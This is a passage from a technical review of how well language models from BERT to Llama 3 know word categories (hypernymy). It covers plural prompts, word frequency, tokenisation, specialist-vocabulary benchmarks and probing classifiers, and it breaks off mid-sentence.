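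Limiting the answers to nine categories prevents BERT from answering "common". But if BERT gives most of the probability to adjectives, every category gets a low probability, and small differences that have little to do with the noun can decide which comes first. The six published examples suggest that this happened. "Trees" was among BERT's top three categories for robins, trout, cars and aircraft, and "fish" was among the top three for trout, cars, aircraft and bedbugs. These examples were picked to show BERT's mistakes, so they may not be typical, but it looks like BERT gives certain categories a higher probability whatever the noun. Dividing each category's probability by the one it gets when the sentence names no particular noun would correct for this, but Ravichander and colleagues compared the raw probabilities.

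They also report that, for every category they plotted, BERT gave the right answer a higher probability in the singular than in the plural. But even a model with a perfect grasp of hypernymy would show this difference, because adjectives and verb forms take up more of the probability after "are".

Jain and Espinosa Anke found that prompts that express hypernymy unambiguously beat ambiguous ones, and "are" is at least as ambiguous as "is a". Liu and colleagues tested "such as" prompts, which use plurals, and "is a" prompts on the same nouns. When they pooled the answers across wordings, the "such as" prompts did almost as well. They accepted a correct category anywhere in the top ten, which is more lenient than requiring it to come first, but the result suggests that plural nouns are not much of an obstacle in a suitable phrase.

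The singular prompt also contains a clue that the plural one lacks, since "an" before the gap gives *insect* away. Ravichander and colleagues do not report accuracy for each category, but their largest category has 132 nouns, so at most 132 are insects. BERT got 135 fewer nouns right in the plural than in the singular. The clue would therefore not quite account for the whole drop even if BERT got every insect right in the singular because of "an" and every one wrong in the plural. Its real effect must be a good deal smaller, since BERT can recognise some insects without it. Only two of Ettinger's 18 nouns are insects, yet BERT got four nouns wrong in the plural that it had got right in the singular, including *robin* and *car*.

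Hanna and Mareček did not use plural prompts because plural category names can split into several tokens, but this does not seem to be a problem here. Seven of the nine categories ("birds", "insects", "fish", "vehicles", "buildings", "trees" and "flowers") appear as BERT's answers in the published examples, so each must be a single token. The other two, "tools" and "vegetables", don't appear there, but both are common words that BERT probably stores as single tokens. Even if it splits them, that could not explain why it ranked "trees" above "vehicles" for cars.

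A model may store a singular noun as one token but split its plural into pieces, and so in effect learn them as two separate words. This may be part of the reason BERT does worse on plurals, but a model with a systematic grasp of hypernymy should still be able to handle them, just as someone who knows what an awl is also knows what awls are.

A fairer comparison would be "A robin is a type of ___" and "Robins are a type of ___". Both require a noun, both have "bird" as the answer, and neither has "a" or "an" before the blank as a clue. They differ only in whether the subject and verb are singular or plural.

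### How models represent singular and plural

Research on grammar makes it unlikely that BERT did badly because it handles plural nouns poorly in general. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) examines how BERT chooses between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". To choose correctly, a model has to identify *boy* as the subject and as singular.

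They first trained a simple classifier to tell from BERT's internal vector for a word whether the word is singular or plural. It could do so almost perfectly at every layer of the network. But information can be present in a model without affecting what the model does, so they then erased it and watched for the effect. If **r** is the vector for a word and **θ** is the direction that the classifier uses, the erased vector is:

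**r′** = **r** − (**θ**·**r** ÷ **θ**·**θ**) **θ**

This subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the classifier's direction. Lasri and colleagues repeated the process with new classifiers until none could recover grammatical number. BERT then got worse at choosing the verb, so it must have been using the erased information. They also found that BERT represents number differently in nouns and verbs. The information passes from the subject to the verb between the third and eighth of BERT's twelve layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

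Models also learn grammatical number easily, even for unusual words. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested BERT and two autoregressive models, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, on hundreds of nouns for people and animals. They checked which sentence each model gave a higher probability in pairs such as "The zombie walks" and "The zombie walk". A noun's frequency explained at most 0.1% of the differences between nouns, even though some were more than ten thousand times as common as others. BERT's category answers, by contrast, do depend somewhat on how common the noun is. Yu and colleagues also added an invented noun to BERT and GPT-2, either "wug" as a singular or "wuz" as a plural, and report that the models can learn its grammar from just five training sentences. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026)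 uses a similar method, with 30 short texts such as "One wug" and "Several wugs".

None of this shows that a model connects *robins* with *robin*. Each form may be a separate token, and nothing in the token numbers links the two, so the model has to learn from text that they are related. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give examples from Pythia, a family of open autoregressive models. In Pythia, "go" is token 564 and "goes" is token 4566, while "uphold" is one token and "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds".

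Their experiments suggest how a model might do this. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that translate a model's internal vectors into short lists of active "features", each of which tends to have a recognisable meaning. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, they looked for features that differ between singular and plural nouns, changed them, and measured the effect on the next verb. For each of 367 verbs they calculated how much the model preferred the singular form:

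preference = ln(P(singular form) ÷ P(plural form))

A positive value means that, say, "is" is more probable than "are". A single score combines these values, giving less weight to unlikely verbs.

Removing the plural features from a noun such as *dogs* made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to *dog* made it produce plural ones, though less reliably. Features marking singular nouns had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, roughly as English adds an "s" to a noun. They found similar results in Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion).

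If *robins* is represented as *robin* plus a mark for the plural, what a model has learned about the category of robins could carry over to the plural. This would help explain why newer models might do better than BERT, but the study tested verbs, not categories. Number and meaning are also not completely separate. One feature in the small Pythia model seemed to mark only plural nouns for people, such as *children*, and another marked plural nouns for living things.

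### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 576-noun test on an autoregressive model, or any other study in which such a model names the category of the same nouns in both the singular and the plural. The closest study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), used only plurals. It gave five models prompts such as "Roses are a type of ___" and counted how often the most probable next word was the right category. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma 2 with two to eight billion parameters and no extra training to follow instructions. They scored between 97% and 99%.

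The models got at most 3% of the plurals wrong, so even without a singular test, we know they could get at most 3% of the nouns right only in the singular. The figure for BERT in the earlier study was 31%. The plural does not seem to be a problem for these models when the prompt makes clear that the answer should be a category.

The two figures come from quite different tests, however. The phrase "are a type of" makes the relation explicit, and the answer stays in the singular. The models had to pick the right word from their whole vocabulary, which is harder than choosing from nine categories, but the nouns were easier. Hanna and colleagues took them from their earlier study, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which used category norms and so contains mostly familiar words. That study used prompts of the form "diamonds, and other ___" and tested the smallest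 version of GPT-2, from 2019. The model did so badly that the researchers kept only the 198 items on which it clearly favoured the right category. In their 2025 paper, they do not say whether they applied the same filter. For that paper they also chose tasks that their models were good at, because they wanted to find out which parts of each model perform those tasks.

That part of the study suggests that naming a category and handling number depend on somewhat different mechanisms. For each task, the researchers looked for a "circuit", a small set of connections that can reproduce most of the model's performance when they replace the signals in all the others with signals from a different input. The circuits for verb agreement and for forming the plurals of invented words resembled each other, while the one for naming categories shared more connections with those for tracking people and objects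 in a passage. When the researchers instead measured how well the circuit for one task could perform another, naming categories grouped with the grammatical tasks, so the separation is only partial. The same five models did well on both kinds of grammatical task, scoring 92% to 98% on verb agreement and 86% to 93% on invented plurals.

*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) also compares singular and plural wording in chat models, but it asks about general claims rather than categories. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova tested seven open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, with between 7 billion and roughly 47 billion parameters. They used about 650 generic statements from a 2023 dataset by Allaway and co-workers, some with a bare plural ("Sea snails have a hard shell") and some with a singular ("A deciduous tree can be identified by its leaves"). For each statement that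 a model accepted as true, they added another sentence and asked again. If the claim was that birds fly, the added sentence could be an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("Owls fly") or an unrelated fact about hoes.

People still accept "Birds fly" after a reminder about penguins, and a sentence about owls or hoes should not make anyone doubt it either. Yet all seven models agreed with the original statements significantly less often after each kind of sentence. For four of them, agreement fell below 50% after an unrelated sentence. Changing the context affected agreement far more than changing the noun from singular to plural, which made no notable difference. But the singular and plural statements made different claims, so the study does not show whether a model would give the same answer to one claim in both forms.

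## Comparisons with text counts: rare words and unseen pairs

Researchers can also count how often a word or a pair of words occurs in text like BERT's training text, and check whether the counts predict which answers BERT gets right. The count for a single noun shows how much text BERT had to learn it from, while the count for a pair, such as *robin* and *bird* in one phrase, shows how often BERT could have read the answer. Common nouns tend to appear beside their hypernyms more often than rare nouns do, so a study that counts only nouns or only pairs can mistake one effect for the other.

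### Rare, medium and frequent nouns

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Rare Words*, built a test set called WNLaMPro (WordNet Language Model Probing) to test how BERT's answers depend on a word's frequency. They counted how often each word occurs in a Wikipedia corpus of slightly under a billion words. Words with fewer than 10 occurrences are "rare", those with 10 to 99 are "medium", and those with 100 or more are "frequent". The hypernym questions cover 1,191 rare nouns, 1,785 medium ones and 4,750 frequent ones.

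The acceptable answers for a noun are the WordNet hypernyms of its two most common senses, up to three steps above it. Schick and Schütze left out very general hypernyms such as *object*, and any that BERT splits into several tokens. Nouns in all three bands have about four acceptable answers each, so the number of acceptable answers doesn't give common nouns an advantage.

They gave BERT several prompts for each noun, such as "A lingonberry is a ___" and "A lingonberry is a kind of ___", and kept only the best result, because they wanted to test BERT's grasp of the noun and not of the prompt. A noun's score is 1 divided by the rank of the first acceptable answer, or 0 if none of BERT's first 100 answers is acceptable. The average over all nouns is the mean reciprocal rank:

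mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) ÷ n

Suppose BERT's first answer for *lime* is acceptable, its fourth answer for *book* is the first acceptable one, and it has no acceptable answer for *lingonberry*. The three scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, and their mean is 0.42. This is about what the smaller BERT model scored on frequent nouns:

| Model | Rare nouns | Medium nouns | Frequent nouns |
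|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| BERT, larger | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.462 |

Both models do worse on rarer nouns. The larger model's advantage is 0.046 on frequent nouns but only 0.008 on rare ones. Frequency affects grammar much less. Yu and colleagues found that it explains almost none of the differences between nouns in verb agreement.

BERT's individual answers show the same contrast. For "A lime is a ___" its three most likely words were *lime*, *lemon* and *fruit*, while for "A kumquat is a ___" they were *noun*, *horse* and *dog*. Ravichander and colleagues suspected that *horse* and *dog* were BERT's default answers to unfamiliar prompts.

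BERT improved steeply with word frequency on a related task, in which it had to name another member of the same category, such as *pizza* for *samosa*. For words that occurred at most 256 times, its first acceptable answer most often ranked between 64th and 128th. For more frequent words, it was among the first 16 more than half the time. BERT seems to need a few hundred examples of a word before it reliably associates the word with others of its kind.

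Lower scores on rare nouns are compatible with both recall and a learned relation, so they do not decide between the two.

### Splitting and repairing rare words

BERT's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, also puts rare words at a disadvantage by breaking them into pieces, often in unhelpful places. It splits *unicycle* into un-ic-y-cle, although *uni* and *cycle* would have pointed to the meaning. BERT's likeliest answers for "A unicycle is a ___" were *structure*, *unit* and *chain*. Other words have no meaningful parts. The tokeniser splits *salsify*, a root vegetable, into sal-si-fy, and BERT's guesses at its category were *cocktail*, *toilet*, *noun* and *boat*.

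Schick and Schütze tried to repair this with a method called attentive mimicking, which gives a rare word a single vector in place of its pieces. It has five steps:

1. The method lists the overlapping strings of letters in the word. Each string has its own learned vector, and the average of these is the spelling vector. Because the strings overlap, the method doesn't depend on cutting the word in the right place.
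2. It collects sentences that contain the word and averages the vectors of the words in each sentence. It then averages the sentences, giving more weight to those that resemble the others. The reasoning is that two sentences that reveal a word's meaning are usually more alike than two random ones.
3. It combines the two results into one vector, **v** = α**Ac** + (1 − α)**f**, where **f** is the spelling vector and **c** is the vector from the sentences. The matrix **A** and the weight α come from training, and α can differ from word to word.
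4. In training, the method builds vectors for words that occur at least 100 times and adjusts itself until they are close to the vectors that BERT already has for those words. This is the "mimicking".
5. For a rare word, the new vector replaces the pieces in the prompt.

The fourth step needs one BERT vector per word, but BERT splits many words into several pieces. Schick and Schütze therefore put each such word between randomly chosen words and recorded how it affected BERT's internal vectors for its neighbours. They then searched for the single vector whose effect was closest to this. These substitutes scored almost as well as the original pieces.

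The repair improved BERT's hypernym scores on rare nouns only slightly. The smaller model's score rose from 0.276 to 0.300, which closes about a sixth of the gap between rare and frequent nouns, and the larger model's rose from 0.284 to 0.299. On frequent nouns the new vectors did worse than BERT's own (0.377 against 0.416 for the smaller model), so Schick and Schütze suggest using them only for rare words.

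Scores for other relations rose much more. The smaller model's score on rare words rose from 0.149 to 0.449 for antonyms, and from 0.020 to 0.254 when the task was to correct a misspelling. The test has only 41 rare antonym questions, but the antonym score for medium-frequency words rose even more, from 0.089 to 0.511.

The difference probably comes from how much a word's spelling reveals about the answer. The antonym of "unaccessible" is inside the word, and a misspelling is nearly the same as the correct word, but the spelling of *kumquat* or *salsify* gives no hint of *fruit* or *vegetable*. Across all the relations, the method's score fell from 0.258 to 0.138 without the spelling, but only to 0.227 without the sentences. If bad splitting were the main reason BERT gets the categories of rare nouns wrong, a method that works so well on antonyms should have helped hypernyms more. The more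 likely cause is a lack of text about the nouns, and the method could add little because it learned from less text than BERT did.

### Does BERT work like an index of phrases?

Ravichander and colleagues compared BERT's answers with two counts from Wikipedia. The nouns that BERT put in the right category occurred 5,098 times on average, and the others 4,360 times. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05), and they conclude that BERT is "particularly vulnerable to low-frequency phenomena". But a 17% gap is small, since word frequencies can differ a thousandfold or more. A few very common nouns can also raise an average substantially. The results by frequency band in WNLaMPro are better evidence that rarity matters.

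For the other count, Ravichander and colleagues searched Wikipedia for each pair of a noun and its category in the pattern "x is a y", as in "a robin is a bird". BERT was right on 78.3% of the pairs they found and 67.5% of all 576 pairs. The researchers suggest that BERT may therefore work like an n-gram index, a stored list of word sequences. Such an index would complete "A robin is a ___" by looking up which word usually comes next, without representing the category of birds.

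The comparison understates the effect, because the 67.5% includes the pairs that appear in the pattern. Accuracy on the other pairs must be lower, but Ravichander and colleagues do not report how many pairs they found. If s is the share of pairs found, then:

accuracy on the other pairs = (67.5 − 78.3 × s) ÷ (1 − s)

The exact figure, 78.34%, puts a lower limit on the share. It must be a whole number of right answers divided by a whole number of pairs, and no number of pairs below 157 gives 78.34% after rounding. (For instance, 47 out of 60 is 78.33%, and 76 out of 97 is 78.35%.) So at least 27% of the pairs appear in the pattern. Four of the possible numbers give these results:

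| Pairs found in "x is a y" | Share of all pairs | Right on these pairs | Right on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 27% | 123 (78.3%) | 266 of 419 (63.5%) |
| 277 | 48% | 217 (78.3%) | 172 of 299 (57.5%) |
| 374 | 65% | 293 (78.3%) | 96 of 202 (47.5%) |
| 434 | 75% | 340 (78.3%) | 49 of 142 (34.5%) |

The gap between the two groups is therefore at least 15 points, and it could be more than 40. The smaller shares seem more likely because many of the nouns are obscure, and Wikipedia more often calls something "a species of small bird" than simply "a bird".

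A strict index of "x is a y" phrases would have to guess on pairs it didn't contain, and random guessing is right 11% of the time. BERT does much better than that in every row of the table. Even if three-quarters of the pairs appeared in this pattern, BERT would still beat the 23% accuracy of always naming the largest category. So BERT must be doing more than looking up this phrase.

A broader index could still explain the results. A pair that never appears as "x is a y" may appear in "birds such as x" or "x is a small brown bird", and BERT also learned from books that this count leaves out. But the more patterns the index covers and the more loosely it matches them, the harder it is to distinguish from a model that has learned what the patterns have in common.

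The gap itself is also hard to interpret. The nouns that appear in the pattern are probably more typical members of their categories, as well as more common. *Robin* is easier to classify than *imaret* and likelier to appear in a sentence that names its category. People also do better with typical members of a category, and nobody takes this as a sign that they are looking up phrases. To show that BERT relies on phrases it has read, researchers would have to match the nouns for typicality as well as frequency.

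The plural prompts could also test whether BERT depends on exact word sequences. If it does, nouns that appear in "x is a y" should lose most of their advantage in "Robins are ___", which is a different sequence. Ravichander and colleagues did not split the plural answers by whether the noun appears in "x is a y", but their test items are public, so other researchers could.

### Evidence against a strong role for frequency

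Cao and colleagues found little connection between a word's frequency and how well models do on it. They took frequencies from a large collection of American English and correlated the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3 on individual words with the frequency of those words and of the acceptable answers. For every model, the median Spearman's ρ was below 0.30, where 1 means the most frequent words always get the best scores and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. At 0.30, frequency would explain about 9% of the variation in rank. They conclude that the frequency of single words is unlikely to determine what models learn about relations between words.

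This conflicts with WNLaMPro less than it seems to. Cao and colleagues used only words in the vocabularies of all six models, so BERT stores each one as a single token. This leaves out nearly every word that Schick and Schütze would call rare, including those that the tokeniser splits. Both studies could be right if frequency matters a great deal below a few hundred occurrences and very little above that. Cao and colleagues also note that they counted only single words, and that counts of words together might lead to a different conclusion. One reason to think so is that every model did best on antonyms. They suggest this may be because antonyms so often appear together, in phrases such as "day or night".

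Frequency can also help a method appear to detect hypernymy. General words are usually more common than specific ones, so guessing that the more common of two words is the hypernym is often right. *More than just Frequency?* (Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2021) tested this rule on 106,397 hypernym pairs from WordNet, leaving out pairs such as *dog* and *lapdog*, where one word contains the other. The rule was right for 73.2% of the pairs tested. Three established methods that compare the contexts of the two words did no better, scoring between 71.8% and 73.0%. They mostly made the same choices as the frequency rule and mostly failed on pairs where the specific word was more common. A model's score at picking the more general of two words therefore has to be compared with this rule's score. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a similar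 bias in newer models when they judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Words missing from the training text

Few researchers have tested models on words that were absent from their training data. Chen, Lin and Klein (2020) did so in *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models*, which tried to rebuild parts of WordNet. They trained existing language models further on true and false sentences like "A dog is a mammal", so that each model learned to score how likely one term was to be the immediate hypernym of another. An algorithm then arranged each set of 10 to 50 terms into the tree with the highest total score. The test trees did not overlap with the training trees. The best model, the larger RoBERTa, had an F-score of 63.5 using the terms alone, more than seven points higher than the best earlier system, which could search the web.

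BERT's original training text is not available, so Chen and colleagues recreated it from Wikipedia and a website of free books. More than 97% of the terms appeared at least once in the recreated text. They report that their model did not do substantially worse on links involving a missing term, even though a model that only recalled phrases would have nothing to recall for such a term. They also report that it did well on rare terms.

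This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they give no figures for the comparison and it covers few terms. The trees used for analysis contain about 2,300 terms, of which probably fewer than 70 were missing from BERT's training text. The model was also RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text than BERT, so some of those missing terms may well be in its training text. The model may also have learned part of the skill from its further training on true and false examples, but that training cannot account for most of the result. The same network, trained on the same examples but not on ordinary text first, scored 29.3 on the trees used for analysis, compared with 67.4 for the pretrained model.

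Another result from the same study supports the view that pairs matter. Chen and colleagues collected definitions of the terms from Wikipedia and two dictionaries, and split the links by whether either term appears in the other's definition. When given no definitions, the model found 60.9% of the links where a definition connects the two terms and only 32.1% of the others. Writers are likely to mention two terms together if a definition connects them, so the model did much better on pairs it had probably read. The reason is again unclear, because some of WordNet's links are odd enough that hardly anyone would write them down. In one tree, the model put botflies directly under flies, while WordNet puts *gadfly* in between.

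### Species, medicines and products

The tests so far use models from 2018 to 2024 and mostly everyday nouns. Specialist vocabularies can be used to test newer models on rare words. In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) compiled a benchmark, TaxoGlimpse, from ten classification systems. These range from the product categories of eBay, Amazon and Google to systems for diseases, side effects of medicines, languages and living things. The smallest has 595 entries and the largest, a database of organisms, has about 2.2 million. To measure how familiar each system is, the researchers searched Google for the exact names of 100 random entries and averaged the number of results. By this measure, the shopping categories were among the most familiar.

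The questions ask about one step in the hierarchy, such as "Is Sinitic language a type of Sino-Tibetan language?", and the model can answer yes, no or "I don't know". The right answer is no for half of the questions. In the easy version, the wrong category is picked at random from the same level as the correct one. In the hard version, it is a sibling of the correct category, so the model has to tell close neighbours apart. A multiple-choice version uses three such siblings as the wrong options.

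Sun and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude 3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The models did well on shopping categories and significantly worse on specialist subjects such as biology. Most also did worse on specific entries than on general ones. GPT-4, for example, correctly placed the Sinitic languages in the Sino-Tibetan family but got two of the most specific links wrong, including the one between Hailu, a dialect, and Hakka Chinese. Larger models were not always better. Training on the subject helped consistently, but neither worked examples nor instructions to reason step by step made much difference to the best models.

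Replacing "a type of" with "a kind of" or "a sort of" in the question produced similar results, whereas small changes in wording had changed BERT's scores a great deal. These models seem to handle hypernymy more consistently than BERT, and to fail mainly because they lack information about particular terms.

Newer models do better on species. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 on 21,955 species, most of them obscure, that conservationists had assessed for extinction risk in 2022 and 2023. The models answered multiple-choice questions on each species' classification, from kingdom down to family, without searching the web. They averaged 98.0% when the wrong options were random and 91.8% when they were close relatives of the right one. GPT-4.1 did best, with 99.5% and 96.9%.

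These scores do not show that the models have much information about each species. The same models gave the right conservation status for only 27.2% of the species and did badly at listing the countries where they live. Scientific names may make classification easier because they begin with the genus. The grey wolf is *Canis lupus*, for example, and *Canis* also covers dogs and coyotes. A model given the scientific name of an unfamiliar species can therefore find its family from the genus, which occurs in text much more often. This is a kind of inference, since the model applies what it has learned about a group to a member that may be new to it. But it is easier than working out the category of a kumquat, whose name contains no clue.

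Uryu's questions also stop at the level of family, whereas the TaxoGlimpse questions go down to species. In 2026, accuracy still falls towards the most specific level, at least when the models work from pictures. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports results for 18 general-purpose models that accept images, on 890,000 questions about organisms. Exactly correct answers were 20.7 times less frequent for species than for phylum, the broad level that separates, say, insects and spiders from animals with backbones. Every model showed the same pattern. The paper gives two reasons. There are thousands of species to choose from but only dozens of phyla, and the name of any one species is much rarer in training text. The design cannot separate these reasons, and a model can also fail because it does not recognise the organism in the picture.

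Results on medical and musical terms suggest that specialist vocabulary is not always harder. Moskvoretskii, Neminova and colleagues (2024), in *TaxoLLaMA*, trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on hypernym pairs from WordNet, with a definition of each specific word. One version of their model learned from about 37,000 pairs that excluded all the words in the tests. They then asked it to list hypernyms for the words from the 2018 competition that Hanna and Mareček also used. The competition has a general English set and sets for medicine and music. The mean reciprocal ranks were:

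| Words | After training on WordNet only | After further training on the same subject | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 0.377 | 0.516 | 0.452 |
| Medicine | 0.422 | 0.738 | 0.645 |
| Music | 0.444 | 0.786 | 0.772 |

The model did slightly better on medical and musical terms than on general words even before it was trained on those subjects. A specialist subject often has a small set of recurring categories, which makes the right one easier to guess. This may also be why training on the subject helped so much. In a related experiment, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that about 50 examples were enough to beat the earlier systems on medical terms. That is too few to teach a model much medicine, but enough to show it which general words count as answers. The large gain suggests that Llama 2 already had most of the information it needed but was answering in the wrong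 form or at the wrong level of generality.

It did much worse at placing academic topics in an existing hierarchy. After training on each subject, it scored 30.2 for computer science topics and 31.4 for psychology topics, compared with 45.9 for ordinary nouns on the same scale. Rarity may contribute, but so may the hierarchies, because a research topic's parent category is less clear than a trombone's.

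### Counting pairs in open training text

All the counts for BERT come from reconstructions of its training text, and the makers of most newer models do not release theirs. OLMo, a family of autoregressive models, is an exception because its full training text is public. Researchers can count exactly how often two words appear together in it and compare the counts with results from versions of the model saved at different points in training.

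*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) makes the comparison between pair counts and single-word counts that Cao and colleagues left for others, using facts such as a country's currency or largest city and the head of a company. For each type of fact, it measures how closely a single linear formula matches the way the model gets from subject to answer. This measure correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the pretraining data (r = 0.82) than with how often subjects (0.66) or answers (0.59) appeared. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo needed far fewer joint appearances than the 1-billion-parameter one to reach a nearly perfect score.

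The relations in that study are between named things, however, and no one appears to have published the same analysis for hypernyms. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by counting how often each of the 576 nouns from Ravichander and colleagues appears near the name of its category in OLMo's training text. They could then match nouns for frequency, which the published Wikipedia figures for BERT do not allow.

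Even a strong link between pair counts and accuracy would not settle whether models grasp hypernymy, because the counts themselves reflect the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) confirms that words closer together in WordNet tend to appear together more often. For example, *tree* appears with *plant* more often than with *organism*. The paper shows that these differences are enough to give word vectors a hierarchical arrangement, even if no one designs the model to have one. A model could therefore learn the hierarchy from co-occurrence and still do best on the pairs that co-occur most. Nouns that never appear near their hypernym are a better test.

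How a model stores what it has read also matters. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained Llama and Gemma models further on invented facts. When the facts came in ordinary narrative text, the models mostly learned which words go together. They could answer simple questions about the facts but did badly on every task that required reasoning with them, such as drawing an indirect conclusion. If BERT has learned hypernyms in the same way, it should do well on prompts that resemble its training text and worse when the same fact is worded differently, as it did with plural nouns.

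## Classifiers trained on the models' internal representations

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer and depends on the rest of the sentence. The list has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT model and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Prompting shows only the word the model produces. A model that completes "A daisy is a" with "daisy" may still have vectors that mark a daisy as a flower. Researchers test for this by training probing classifiers on the vectors.

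Ravichander and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

1. They took a Wikipedia sentence for each word, ran it through BERT and kept the word's vector, averaging over its tokens if it had several.
2. They joined four lists end to end: the two vectors, **w**₁ and **w**₂, their difference, **w**₂ − **w**₁, and their product, which multiplies each number in one vector by the matching number in the other.
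3. A network with one hidden layer of 300 units turned the combined list into a yes or a no.

The classifier is a network trained on labelled word pairs, with BERT's parameters kept fixed. If it does well on new pairs, BERT's vectors probably contain some information about hypernymy, but the classifier may have found a shortcut in the list of pairs.

### Memorising the general words

The best-known shortcut is lexical memorisation, which means judging a pair by only one of its words. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) studied it in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, using static word vectors and five collections of word pairs. In the largest collection, a classifier given only the identity of the second word had an F-score of 0.960. Adding information about the words' contexts left the score at 0.960.

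The researchers then divided the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both training and test pairs. The best score on that collection fell to 0.665, and a classifier given only the second word's vector reached 0.637. In four of the five collections, leaving out the first word lowered the score by less than five points. The researchers also made false pairs, such as *banana* and *animal*, by mixing words from true pairs. The classifiers accepted these about 94% as often as the true pairs.

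Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were learning whether the second word was a "prototypical hypernym", a word that tends to name categories. Such words often fill the same slot in Hearst's patterns, and a vector built from a word's contexts records this. The classifiers could not do much more, because of how they combined the vectors. When a simple classifier receives two vectors joined end to end, it judges a new pair (**x**, **y**) by its similarity to each training pair (**x**ₛ, **y**ₛ):

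similarity = **x**·**x**ₛ + **y**·**y**ₛ

The classifier has no term that compares **x** with **y**. After training on apple–fruit and dog–animal, it accepts banana–animal because banana resembles apple and animal was the second word of a true pair. Adding a term for the similarity of **x** and **y** cut the acceptance rate of such mixed-up pairs to about 0.62 times that of true pairs, but overall scores barely improved.

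Ravichander and colleagues added the missing comparison between the two words by taking the product of their vectors. They also checked for shortcuts with a partial-input baseline, a second classifier that receives only the general word's vector. If it beats chance, some answers can be guessed without comparing the words.

A classifier can easily extract information about generality even from static vectors. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) trained a classifier to identify the hypernym in pairs of words from WordNet. It scored 0.92 with word2vec vectors and 0.93 with GloVe vectors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They included every pair in both orders, so the classifier could not rely on position. But they kept only the test pairs, not the individual words in them, out of the training data. Since *animal* is nearly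 always the hypernym, whichever position it takes, the classifier could have memorised which words are usually hypernyms.

### Familiar and unfamiliar categories

Ravichander and colleagues trained their classifier on members of the nine everyday categories. Half the pairs were true, and half were false but similar, such as skyscraper–vehicle. In the "seen" condition, the specific words in the test were new, but the general words had appeared in training. A classifier trained on robin–bird might face gannet–bird. In the "unseen" condition, both words were new. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each classifier judged correctly:

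| Input to the classifier | General word seen in training | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT vectors for both words | 92.8 | 58.5 |
| BERT vector for the general word only | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Static vectors for both words (best result) | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Static vector for the general word only | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| None (always the same answer) | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With familiar categories, BERT's vectors do far better than static ones. The general word alone gives a score no better than chance, so the result can't be lexical memorisation in Levy and colleagues' sense, and the classifier must be using both words. It could do this by learning a separate test for each category, such as whether a word is likely to name a bird, and using the general word to select the test. That would require BERT's vectors to group birds together, but not to encode anything that all category relations have in common.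 Such a classifier would have no test for a new category, and BERT's advantage over static vectors did disappear with new categories.

In 79.4% of their errors, the classifiers accepted a pair that was not in the relation. If that share holds for BERT when both words are new, the classifier accepted about 83% of the true pairs and 66% of the false ones.

Ravichander and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT's vectors contain no systematic hypernymy function that the classifier could find. The design makes that conclusion less secure. With nine categories in all, the classifier in the unseen condition learned from fewer than nine general words, presumably about six. Its 5,900 to 7,900 training examples repeated a few hundred word pairs in different sentences. Six categories may be too few for any classifier to learn what they have in common, even if BERT's vectors encode it.

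Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used a much wider range of general words. They drew 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy) and 1,000 unrelated pairs, and kept all test words out of training. A simple classifier sorted the pairs into these five groups, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. At the best layer of each model, it recognised 54% of the hypernym pairs in Pythia with 70 million parameters, 56% in GPT-2 and 75% in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. So something about hypernymy carries over to new words in these models, and more of it in the largest.

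Their setup differs from Ravichander and colleagues' in another way that probably matters. They put both words into one sentence, such as "Consider A and B together", and averaged the vectors of all its tokens, so the model could compare the two words before the classifier received anything. Ravichander and colleagues took the two words from separate sentences, which left the whole comparison to the classifier.

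### Depth and distance in WordNet

Some researchers have tried to recover the shape of the hierarchy instead of single pairs. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, looked for two quantities in the vectors of the larger BERT model: a word's depth in WordNet, meaning how far it is from the top, and the number of steps between two words. Together these would be enough to identify hypernyms. In a tree, the path from *robin* to any of its hypernyms only goes up, so:

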